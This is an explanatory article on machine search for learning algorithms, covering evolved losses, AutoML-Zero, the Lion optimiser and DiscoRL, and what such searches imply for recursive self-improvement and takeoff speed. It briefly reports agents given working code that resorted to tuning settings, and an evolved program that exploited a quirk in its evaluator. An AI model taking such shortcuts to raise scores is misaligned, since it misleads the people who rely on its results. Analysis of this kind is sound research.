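# AI-driven discovery of machine-learning algorithms and what it implies for takeoff speed

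## How a machine searches for a learning algorithm, and why it bears on takeoff

Algorithm discovery in machine learning means using computer programs to design the procedures by which other programs learn. People have designed most of these procedures by hand and tested them by experiment. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have also built systems that generate many possible procedures, test how well the models trained with each one perform, and keep the best. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes algorithm discovery from most automated machine learning, which adapts human-designed methods to new data.

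Learning algorithms produce AI systems, so if AI finds better algorithms, the next AI systems may be better at finding them, and progress might speed up. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would then pass from roughly human-level research ability to something far beyond it.

### The parts of a learning algorithm

A simple example of machine learning is fitting a line to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) with a model that predicts y as w times x. The adjustable number w is called a weight. Large language models have billions of weights.

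Training needs a formula for how wrong the model is, called the loss function or learning objective. A common choice is the average of the squared errors, which for these two points is 2.5(w − 2)². With w starting at 0, the loss is 10. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is 5(w − 2), or −10 at the start. The minus sign means raising w lowers the loss.

The optimiser uses a formula called the update rule to turn the gradient into a change in the weight. In the simplest update rule, gradient descent, the computer multiplies the gradient by a small fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75, approaching the right answer, 2. The loss falls from 10 to 2.5, then to 0.625, then to about 0.16.

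A search could replace any part of this algorithm. Replacing the loss, for example, can change what the model learns. Suppose a typing mistake adds a third point, (1, 20). The best w jumps from 2 to 5 under squared error but stays at 2 under absolute error, which counts a miss of 18 as 18 instead of 324. The update rule could use only the sign of the gradient, or an average of recent gradients, and the learning rate could shrink during training. In larger models, a search could also change the structure of the network and the training loop.

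The search space is the set of candidates a system can express, and it depends on what the designers leave open. Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a generator of practice problems in which each part can be left open or fixed separately. One sample task comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The task leaves the loss and the network open and fixes the optimiser and training loop.

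Choosing how wide to make the search space involves a trade-off. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), a paper on automated optimiser design, a search over unrestricted code is flexible but produces many invalid or brittle programs, while a narrow space is easy to check but yields only local variants of known methods.

### The outer loop

A search of this kind has two loops. The inner loop trains a model with one candidate algorithm, and the outer loop uses the results to decide which candidates to try next.

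The two-point problem can illustrate a whole search if the learning rate is the only part the system can change. The system starts from 0.1 and proposes two alternatives, 0.2 and 0.5. It trains a model for two steps with each of the three rates, and the evaluator, an automatic test, returns the final loss as the score. The original rate scores 0.625. At 0.5, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the loss climbs to about 51. At 0.2, the first step reaches w = 2, where the loss is zero. The system keeps 0.2, discards the other two, makes new candidates by altering 0.2 slightly, and repeats the process. Real systems do the same with whole programs, often thousands of times.

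The winner of this small search, a learning rate of 0.2, fails on the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), even though they lie on the same line. It makes w alternate between 0 and 4 forever, while the rejected rate of 0.1 reaches the answer in one step. The search had fitted the rule to one dataset. For this reason, Goldie and colleagues divide each task into datasets the system may experiment on and others that stay hidden until the search is over. In their tests, the algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets. Goldie and colleagues also criticize several well-known benchmarks for judging a discovered algorithm on the same datasets that guided its discovery.

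### Where the candidates come from

The oldest kind of proposer makes blind edits. It swaps one operation in a program for another, deletes a line or changes a constant. Evolutionary search keeps many candidate programs at once, edits the better ones in this way and drops the worse. Blind edits need no knowledge of the problem, and they can produce programs that nobody had thought of. Most blind edits break the program or do nothing, so the method depends on running a great many tests that each take little compute.

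Meta-gradients use calculus instead of blind edits to improve a learning rule. In the two-point example, the loss after one training step is 10(1 − 5r)², where r is the learning rate. Its derivative with respect to r is −50 at r = 0.1, so a higher rate would lower the loss. Raising r to 0.15 cuts it from 2.5 to 0.625. The same calculation works on a rule with thousands of adjustable numbers, such as a small neural network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes, and shows which way to move all of them at once. However, the designer must fix the form of the rule in advance and make it smooth enough to differentiate. *OPTScientist* also says that neural-network optimisers are often hard to interpret, expensive to train and sensitive to the problems used in their training.

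A language model can also write the candidates. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to systems that give the model a list of earlier attempts with their scores and ask for a better one. FunSearch, published in 2024, ran an evolutionary search in which a language model edited the candidates, replacing random changes. A later system, EoH, evolved a plain-language idea alongside each piece of code and needed far fewer calls to the model than FunSearch. Another, ReEvo, had the model compare two programs and write down how to improve on them before writing the next.

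Such edits benefit from everything the model has learned about mathematics and code, but this also means the model may be recalling a published method. Peran and colleagues consider it unresolved how far these systems find new ideas and how far they recombine old ones. They also point out that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs reached the system's best-known mathematical result, so an announced discovery can conceal a low success rate. Goldie and colleagues cite a case in which agents (language models acting over many steps) started with complete working code and resorted to tuning its settings.

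### What the evaluator allows

Every proposer depends on the evaluator, and training uses most of the compute. A budget of 10,000 chip-hours allows ten training runs of 1,000 hours each, or 10,000 one-hour runs on a miniature model. Most searches use something close to the second option, on the assumption that what works best in miniature also works best at full size. A test's fidelity is how well it predicts the result that matters. A search with low fidelity will efficiently find algorithms that do well in the small test but not at full size.

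Peran and colleagues observe that language-model search has succeeded mostly on problems that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as packing and routing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect a similar pattern in AI research. They expect larger gains in making trained models cheaper to run, which a short test can confirm, than in new model architectures, which require expensive training to evaluate.

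Even a faithful evaluator is noisy. Training starts from random numbers, so the same program gets a different score with each random seed. A system that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a candidate that was lucky as well as good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the size of the winner's curse. Suppose true quality among the candidates and the noise both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations s and e. The top-scoring of K candidates appears to lead the average by κ√(s² + e²), where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead reflects true quality.

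Suppose a system tests sixteen optimisers once each, with a true spread of 0.5 points of accuracy and a noise of 1 point. The winner appears to lead by 2.0 points and really leads by 0.4. There are two obvious ways to spend four times as much computing power. Running each of the sixteen four times and averaging halves the noise, and the same formula gives the following:

| How the runs are spent | Apparent lead | Real lead |
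|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, one run each | 2.0 points | 0.40 points |
| 16 candidates, four runs each | 1.25 points | 0.63 points |
| 64 candidates, one run each | 2.6 points | 0.52 points |

The reported gain would be more than twice as large for the search with 64 candidates as for the search with repeated runs, even though the optimiser it found would be slightly worse.

The problem changes when the loop repeats, because each winner becomes the standard for the next round. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores better. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when versions were compared on 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they were compared on 256. *PACE* (2026), a study of small models that modify themselves, found that keeping every change that scored better led to 13 to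 21 accepted changes per run, of which 72 to 100 per cent were false improvements.

There is much stronger evidence that this inflates reported results than that it does lasting harm to the system being improved. In the *PACE* experiments, the weakest model lost about 5 points of real accuracy through accumulated bad edits, while a larger model was unharmed. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered runs. The stricter acceptance rules they tested also did no better over whole runs than simply keeping any edit that improved the score.

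Some systems now check whether an improvement could be due to chance. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments. The system accepts an improvement outright only if it exceeds twice the normal variation between runs, and repeats the run with a new seed if it is smaller. The useful figure for judging someone else's discovery is the score on data that played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 held-out questions removes the selection bias on average, though a single estimate can still be wrong by about 6 points.

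### From better algorithms to takeoff

Researchers measure improvements in methods as algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with less computation. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed for a given level of capability, so halving the computation doubles the efficiency. One simple measure is the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates in their review range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year when every stage of building a model is included. People did most of this work, so the value of a machine-made discovery depends on how much it adds to what researchers would have found anyway.

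The three kinds of proposer differ in how their discoveries could improve the proposer itself. A random editor does not get better at editing when it finds a better optimiser. A language model is produced by a learning algorithm, so developers who train the next model with the improved method may get a better proposer. To do so, they must decide to adopt the discovery and complete a full training run, both of which happen outside the search.

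The idea that such feedback could run away predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" because it could design better machines itself, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

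Good's argument needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process stalls for lack of something that intelligence does not supply, such as computing power. Growth models address whether research yields enough to overcome those obstacles. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that models have improved a great deal at tasks a computer can check, such as coding, but denies that this shows progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need, such as abandoning a failed approach.

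*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several measures of takeoff speed. The most concrete comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise. This test is based on economic output, so AI research could accelerate sharply for some time before the test detected it.

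People usually call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term for quite different things. A research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, sorts the uses by how strong the feedback must be. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy are among those who apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. In the note's example of a stricter use, Lambert requires super-exponential growth, in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy, meaning that a system designs and builds its own successor without people. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses the term in the same way, and its *Technical primer*, from November 2026, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

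Many apparent disagreements about the facts are disagreements about definitions. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude model wrote 80 per cent of the company's merged code, which counts as recursive self-improvement under the loosest definition but not under the strictest. The figure can't show whether the middle definition is met, because it measures a share of code and not a growth rate. Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately, since a fully automated laboratory could make steadily slower progress, while a laboratory full of people could speed up every year with AI help.

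Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI making AI progress speed up without any outside growth in human labour or computing power. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a related test for a chain of systems. Each system must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, because it needs less work for a similar advance or gets a bigger advance from the same resources. These gains must also continue down the chain. A search that finds one better optimiser, however good, is at most the first link in such a chain.

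## AutoML-Zero and Lion: evolving losses and optimisers as small programs

Before language models could write working code, researchers searched for learning algorithms by evolving programs through random edits. Between 2019 and 2023, these searches produced new loss functions, a neural network built from basic arithmetic, and an optimiser called Lion, which Google used in its advertising business. Other groups have since retested evolved losses and Lion, and mostly measured smaller gains than the original papers reported.

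### Loss functions grown as trees

In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019) looked for a replacement for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Cross-entropy depends on the logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the right class, and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

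Their search represented each candidate loss as a tree. The leaves were the true label x, the predicted probability y, and the constants 1 and −1. The other nodes were the four arithmetic operations, logarithms, squares and square roots. The search kept a population of 80 trees, made new ones by swapping branches between two parents, and changed a few nodes at random. A tree's score was the accuracy of a small network after 2,000 training steps on the MNIST handwritten digits. A separate evolutionary method then tuned the coefficients of the best trees.

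The most notable find came from a single run. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen named it Baikal, because its graph resembles the bed of the Siberian lake:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ln(yᵢ) − xᵢ/yᵢ]

Here n is the number of classes, and xᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With two classes, if the network gives the right one probability p, the loss is ½[1/p − ln p − ln(1 − p)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives p² = ½, so the loss is lowest at p ≈ 0.71, where it equals 1.49. It is 1.69 at p = 0.5 and 2.81 at p = 0.99, so Baikal penalises a network for being nearly certain, even when it is right.

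A probability of 0.71 is still enough for the classifier to pick the right class. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen think the penalty discourages overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Baikal's advantage grew when they trained on fewer examples, as we would expect if they are right.

Average accuracy on MNIST over ten networks rose from 98.99 per cent with cross-entropy to 99.33 with Baikal and 99.47 with the tuned coefficients. Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, without a new search. Part of the tuned version's gain may come from a larger effective learning rate. Its coefficients multiply Baikal's two terms by about 2.7 and 5.0, and in plain gradient descent, multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. The MNIST networks all used a learning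 rate of 0.01, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the formula's shape from the effect of its scale.

Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, compared several kinds of learned loss under matched conditions. They considered that the original two-stage method required too much computation to run at scale, so they instead tested evolved trees without coefficient tuning and their own method, which tunes the coefficients with meta-gradients. On CIFAR-10, their tuned losses beat cross-entropy on all seven networks they tried. ResNet-18's error, for example, fell from 6.6 to 5.3 per cent.

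They then used the same losses on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The tuned losses lowered the error on five networks and raised it on two, and all but one of these changes were smaller than one percentage point. The untuned losses lowered it on three and raised it on four. Raymond and colleagues observed that gains were generally smaller than earlier papers had reported. Losses written by a language model can have the same problem. In *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026), a model wrote losses for ranking hotels, and they lost nearly all their gains on held-out data.

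### AutoML-Zero

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen supplied the network and the optimiser and searched only for the loss, whereas *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for almost the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate was a program with three functions that shared a small memory of single numbers, vectors and matrices. Setup filled in starting values, Predict turned an input into a prediction, and Learn received the right answer and changed the values in memory.

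Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, so a program could train by gradient descent only if it computed the gradient with ordinary arithmetic.

The evaluator ran Setup once, then ran Predict followed by Learn on each training example in turn. Afterwards it ran Predict alone on fresh examples and measured the error. A program's score was its median result over several tasks.

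Evolution began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle the system removed the oldest program, picked ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually mutated the copy. A mutation could do one of three things:

- insert or delete one instruction
- replace all the instructions in one function with random ones
- change one argument of an instruction, such as a constant or a memory address.

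In most tasks, the program had to tell apart two kinds of CIFAR-10 image, such as cats and dogs. Real and colleagues used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other nine to select among the best programs. They also used random projections to reduce each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The system detected programs that behaved identically and reused their scores, which made the search four times faster. With this and other optimisations, one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main experiments used 10,000 parallel processes and ran for about five days.

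#### What the search found

Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs were. They generated random programs for linear regression, the line-fitting problem from the previous section with eight inputs instead of one. They made the task easy by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program's length, but only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written solution. Evolution succeeded five times as often for the same number of tests, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

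When the answers came from a "teacher", a small neural network with random weights, random search found no solutions but evolution did. When programs were scored on a single teacher, evolution produced one with that teacher's weights written in as constants. With 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, memorised weights were useless, so evolution produced a two-layer network that learned its weights by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients layer by layer. In this experiment the designers allowed only the operations that such a network needs.

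With the full range of operations and the image tasks, 13 of 20 searches produced a program that beat a two-layer network on the reserved pairs. The best program contained several techniques that researchers already knew:

- It added random noise to the input, which probably reduced overfitting.
- It multiplied inputs by one another, where a simple network only adds up weighted inputs.
- It rescaled every gradient to the same length.
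- It made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps, which picks the same class as their average would.

The summed weights depended on a quirk of the evaluator, which never ran Learn in the final test. Predict ended by replacing the current weights with the sum, and Learn began by restoring them. The swap had no effect in training, where the two functions alternate, but in the final test the sum stayed in place.

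Real and colleagues then tested this program on full-size CIFAR-10 images. They tuned its constants and gave the hand-designed models as much computing power for tuning as the whole search had used. The evolved program reached 84.06 per cent accuracy, against 82.22 for the two-layer network and 77.65 for a linear model. It was also the most accurate of the three on three other image datasets, beating the two-layer network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

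Real and colleagues ran further searches from the working network on different tasks. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known remedy for scarce data, but none did with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could be longer. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, which helped for reasons the researchers could not explain.

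A two-layer network was a weak baseline even in 2020, and the search could not have gone much further. Its programs handled one example at a time and had no loops. They could not express convolution, the basis of most image networks of the period, and each extra layer would have had to evolve separately. People also had to work out what each constant in the winning code did before they could use the code on a new task.

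### Random search as a rival

Most automated design at the time was neural architecture search, which looks for good arrangements of a network's layers and connections. Early systems used thousands of processor-days per search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) asked how much of the field's success came from the search method. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but on a standard text-prediction benchmark they had tried only one or eight random designs.

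Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same computing power as DARTS, a leading gradient-based method. By stopping weak designs early, they could try more than 300. They also tried a version in which all the random designs shared one set of weights, so they didn't have to train each design separately.

| Method | Perplexity on text | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 59.4 | 3.29% |
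| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The gap of 0.2 between the two best text results is smaller than the variation between random seeds. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best random search with new seeds, it scored 56.5. A hand-designed network reached 54.4. None of the 12 recent architecture-search papers they checked supplied enough code and detail for an exact replication.

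Random search did well because experts had already filled the search space with good parts, so many random combinations worked. AutoML-Zero had the opposite kind of space, where evolution clearly mattered. A high score can come from a good search method or from a search space full of good solutions, so a new method should be compared with random search on the same budget.

### How Google found Lion

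Several members of the AutoML-Zero team next looked for an algorithm they could use in practice. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, kept the idea of evolving short programs but searched only for an optimiser. They started the population from AdamW, the default optimiser for most deep learning, rather than an empty program. Each candidate took the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory slots as inputs, could use 45 mathematical functions, and returned an update.

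Good programs were rare here too. The best of more than two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution beat a search that only adjusted AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times the computing power.

Each test trained a miniature model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an AI chip made by Google. A search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so the system had to test only 20,000 to 30,000. All the searches together used about 3,000 chip-days. Google trained its larger models on 512 newer, faster chips, which would use about the same number of chip-days in six days.

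Those larger models needed more than 10,000 times as much computation as the miniature ones. Chen and colleagues checked candidates on a task about 500 times larger than the miniature and found that the search score often kept rising after the result on the larger task had begun to fall, which happened early in half of 50 runs. So they put promising programs through a series of tests, each about ten times larger than the last, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

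The published optimiser is partly a human design. Software removed the lines of the surviving program that had no effect, and the researchers simplified the rest by hand. They deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after finding that the results were just as good without them. Three other lines divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign. Two more lines updated a running average with the constants 0.899 and 1.109. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, these combine into a single average with a constant of 0.99, whereas the unrounded values give 0.997 and a memory about three times as long.

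### One step of AdamW and of Lion

Both optimisers keep m, a running average of recent gradients called the momentum. AdamW also keeps v, a running average of squared gradients. Slides on Lion from UT Austin give AdamW in full. With g for the gradient, w for the weight, η for the learning rate and t for the number of the step, the rule is:

1. m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
2. v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
3. m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
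4. w ← w − η[m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λw]

The third line corrects for the averages starting at zero, and its effect fades after many steps. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The term λw, called weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero.

Lion has a shorter rule:

1. c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
2. w ← w − η[sign(c) + λw]
3. m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The usual constants are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 for AdamW, and 0.9 and 0.99 for Lion. AdamW takes smaller steps for a weight whose gradients are erratic, whatever their overall size, while Lion moves every weight by the same amount, apart from the decay. This makes Lion's steps larger, so it needs a lower learning rate, and a stronger decay setting to offset that lower rate.

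Suppose that late in training w = 0.5, m = 0.2 and v = 0.25, and the new gradient is −1. AdamW has η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, while Lion has η = 0.0001 and λ = 1.

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average blended with new gradient | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 |
| Gradient part of the step | 0.08/√0.25075 ≈ 0.16 | sign(0.08) = 1 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
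| Amount subtracted from w | 0.001 × 0.21 = 0.00021 | 0.0001 × 1.5 = 0.00015 |
| New weight | 0.49979 | 0.49985 |
| Momentum kept for next step | 0.08 | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.188 |

The last row shows Lion's most unusual feature, which is that it gives the new gradient a weight of 10 per cent when choosing a direction but only 1 per cent in the momentum it stores. Optimisers that use only the gradient's sign had existed since at least 1993, and a 2018 design had combined the sign with momentum. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lion's two weights with one, a small network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, fell from 79.5 to 78.2 per cent, below AdamW's 78.9. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though the resulting optimiser kept AdamW's scaling as well.

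Lion stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two. One image model needed at least 16 chips with AdamW but fitted on 8 with Lion.

Using only the sign also makes Lion sensitive to small changes in the gradient when the blend is near zero. In the example, a gradient of −1.7 would make the blend 0.01, and −1.9 would make it −0.01. AdamW's response would barely change, from 0.02 to −0.02, while Lion's would flip from 1 to −1. Gradients averaged over a small batch of examples are noisy, so Lion should do better with large batches. Chen and colleagues found this in their image tests, where the best batch size was 256 for AdamW and 4,096 for Lion.

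### How the savings held up

Chen and colleagues reported their largest savings on images. An image model trained with Lion matched a model twice its size trained with AdamW, using a third of the computation on two test sets and a fifth on another. An image generator trained with Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On small language models, Lion was 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and the advantage appeared to grow with model size.

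In their largest language experiments, however, Chen and colleagues trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Lion's perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. Lion's models did slightly better on a set of language tasks, but they considered perplexity the more reliable measure. They suggested that the choice of optimiser matters less when the dataset is very large and high-quality.

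#### A better-tuned baseline

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier papers had often claimed that their new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could nearly double AdamW's speed on a model with 100 million weights. If a new optimiser is 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, it will look 2.2 times as fast when compared with an AdamW running at half speed.

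Giving both optimisers the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. They measured speed by the amount of training data. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to match the loss another optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the other optimiser has a speedup of 1.3. They compared only finished runs, because the ranking could change several times during training.

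No optimiser had a speedup above 1.4. Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, so it saved memory with little loss of speed. Its disadvantage grew with model size, the opposite of the trend in Chen and colleagues' small language tests.

Other tests on language models gave broadly similar results. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that the best of many Lion runs did not beat a carefully tuned AdamW at 110 million weights. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on two small models in which AdamW and Lion performed about equally, except on a few tasks, where AdamW did better.

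A second large benchmark confirmed the effect of batch size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but much better with 131,000, where it beat AdamW in short runs. Measurements of Lion therefore disagree partly because of batch size, not only because AdamW was poorly tuned. Neither benchmark covered image tasks, where Lion's largest savings were reported.

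#### Larger models

The fastest optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested, including the hand-designed Muon, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. They were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights, where Muon's lower loss no longer brought better scores on other tasks. Wen and colleagues did not train models as large as 7 billion weights, but they predicted by extrapolation that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at that size when trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

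The search that produced Lion could hardly have found a matrix-based optimiser. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their search space lacked the functions needed to build Shampoo, an early example, and that it favoured programs similar to existing optimisers.

A speedup that shrinks with scale adds less to AI progress than small-scale tests suggest. If algorithmic progress runs at 2.5-fold a year, one of the estimates in the previous section, a 1.4-fold speedup equals about four months of ordinary progress, and a 1.1-fold speedup equals five to six weeks.

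### Where Lion is used now

Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google was using Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. Lion has not displaced AdamW for training large language models. Wen and colleagues noted that none of the newer optimisers had been widely used for this, except a version of Muon used to train the Chinese model Kimi K2.

Researchers now use Lion as a standard point of comparison and as a component of newer designs. *FlashOptim* (2026) describes memory-saving versions of common optimisers, including a version of Lion that follows almost the same training curve as the original. *OLion* (2026) combines Lion's sign step with Muon's matrix treatment. It reached a lower loss than Lion, Muon and AdamW in training runs on models with up to 7 billion weights.

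## DiscoRL: a reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

The searches that found Baikal and Lion worked mostly on problems where each training example came with a right answer. In reinforcement learning the agent gets only rewards, so the learning rule has to do more, which leaves more for a search to discover. The best-known reinforcement-learning rule found by search is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It beat the leading hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, though smaller tests by other researchers in 2026 gave mixed results.

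### What a reinforcement-learning rule must specify

At each step, an agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most agents learn to predict future reward and use the predictions to judge their latest actions. A learning rule must therefore specify what the agent predicts, what target each prediction should move towards, and how predictions and rewards change the policy.

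DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2013, predicts Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The target is Y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the discount γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The loss is (Q − Y)².

Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for stepping through the exit. The prediction for the last step moves towards 1. The step before earns nothing, but its target is 0.99 times the prediction for the last step, so its prediction rises towards 0.99. This is called bootstrapping, because one prediction sets the target for another. DQN usually chooses the action with the highest predicted value, Q. Other rules, such as A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted.

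### Evolved losses, 2018 to 2021

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), from OpenAI, Berkeley and MIT, replaced the loss with a small neural network that took in the agent's recent history. In each round, the outer loop made 64 randomly altered versions of this network and trained four new agents with each. It then shifted the network's weights towards the alterations that had led to the highest final rewards. This method needs no derivative of the training process, but scoring each altered version requires complete training runs.

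On simulated robots with varying bodies or goals, the evolved losses trained agents faster than PPO with only moderate tuning. In several tasks the loss did not take rewards as an input, because the search had already built the goal into it. The losses were less reliable outside the conditions of the search. A hopping robot got worse and eventually failed when trained for longer than in the search. The researchers fixed this by changing how the search initialised its agents.

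In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues evolved loss functions that people could read. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations, and the outer loop used the same kind of evolution as AutoML-Zero. A candidate had to do well at balancing a pole on a cart before the system tried it on harder tasks. The search ran on 300 processors for about three days and covered some 20,000 programs.

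When Co-Reyes and colleagues started from random programs and used only the pole task, the search arrived at DQN's loss without the discount. With a lunar-landing task added, it rediscovered DQN's loss exactly. Starting from DQN instead of random programs raised the final training score by 40 per cent and led to a new loss, DQNReg:

L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a), where δ = Q(s, a) − Y

The extra term pushes predictions down. DQN's target tends to be too high because it contains the highest of several noisy predictions, and the winning score in a search tends to be too high for the same reason. The slope of DQNReg with respect to Q is 2δ + 0.1, which is zero when δ = −0.05, so each prediction settles 0.05 below its target. The target is itself computed from later predictions that are also too low, so ten steps before the end of an episode the total shortfall is almost 0.5. For an agent that stores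 its predictions in a simple table, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.05 from the reward at every step. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true values.

A second loss, DQNClipped, has a longer formula but a similar effect. It pushes down predictions that are slightly above their targets, mostly early in training. For most of training, it behaves like DQN about 95 per cent of the time.

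DQNReg came from a search on three small grid worlds, but it also worked on Atari video games. It beat the published scores of DQN, PPO and an improved version of DQN on all four games that Co-Reyes and colleagues reported. In Road Runner, for example, it scored 65,516, against 44,127 for the next best. Four games are a small sample, and the other algorithms' scores came from earlier papers rather than matched runs. Researchers working by hand had recently proposed similar corrections, so the search found a good idea at about the same time as people did.

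### Learned Policy Gradient

DQNReg changes how an agent learns to predict future reward, but the agent still predicts future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) also let the search determine what the agent predicts. The agents output a policy π and a vector y of 30 numbers to which the researchers assigned no meaning.

The learning rule, called Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, is itself a neural network. It processes a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, so later rewards can affect how it treats earlier actions. For each step it takes in:

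- the reward, the discount and whether the episode ended
- the probability the agent had given to the action it took
- the vector y for the current state and the next one.

It then outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, which change the agent's weights θ as follows:

Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α ∇D(y, ŷ)

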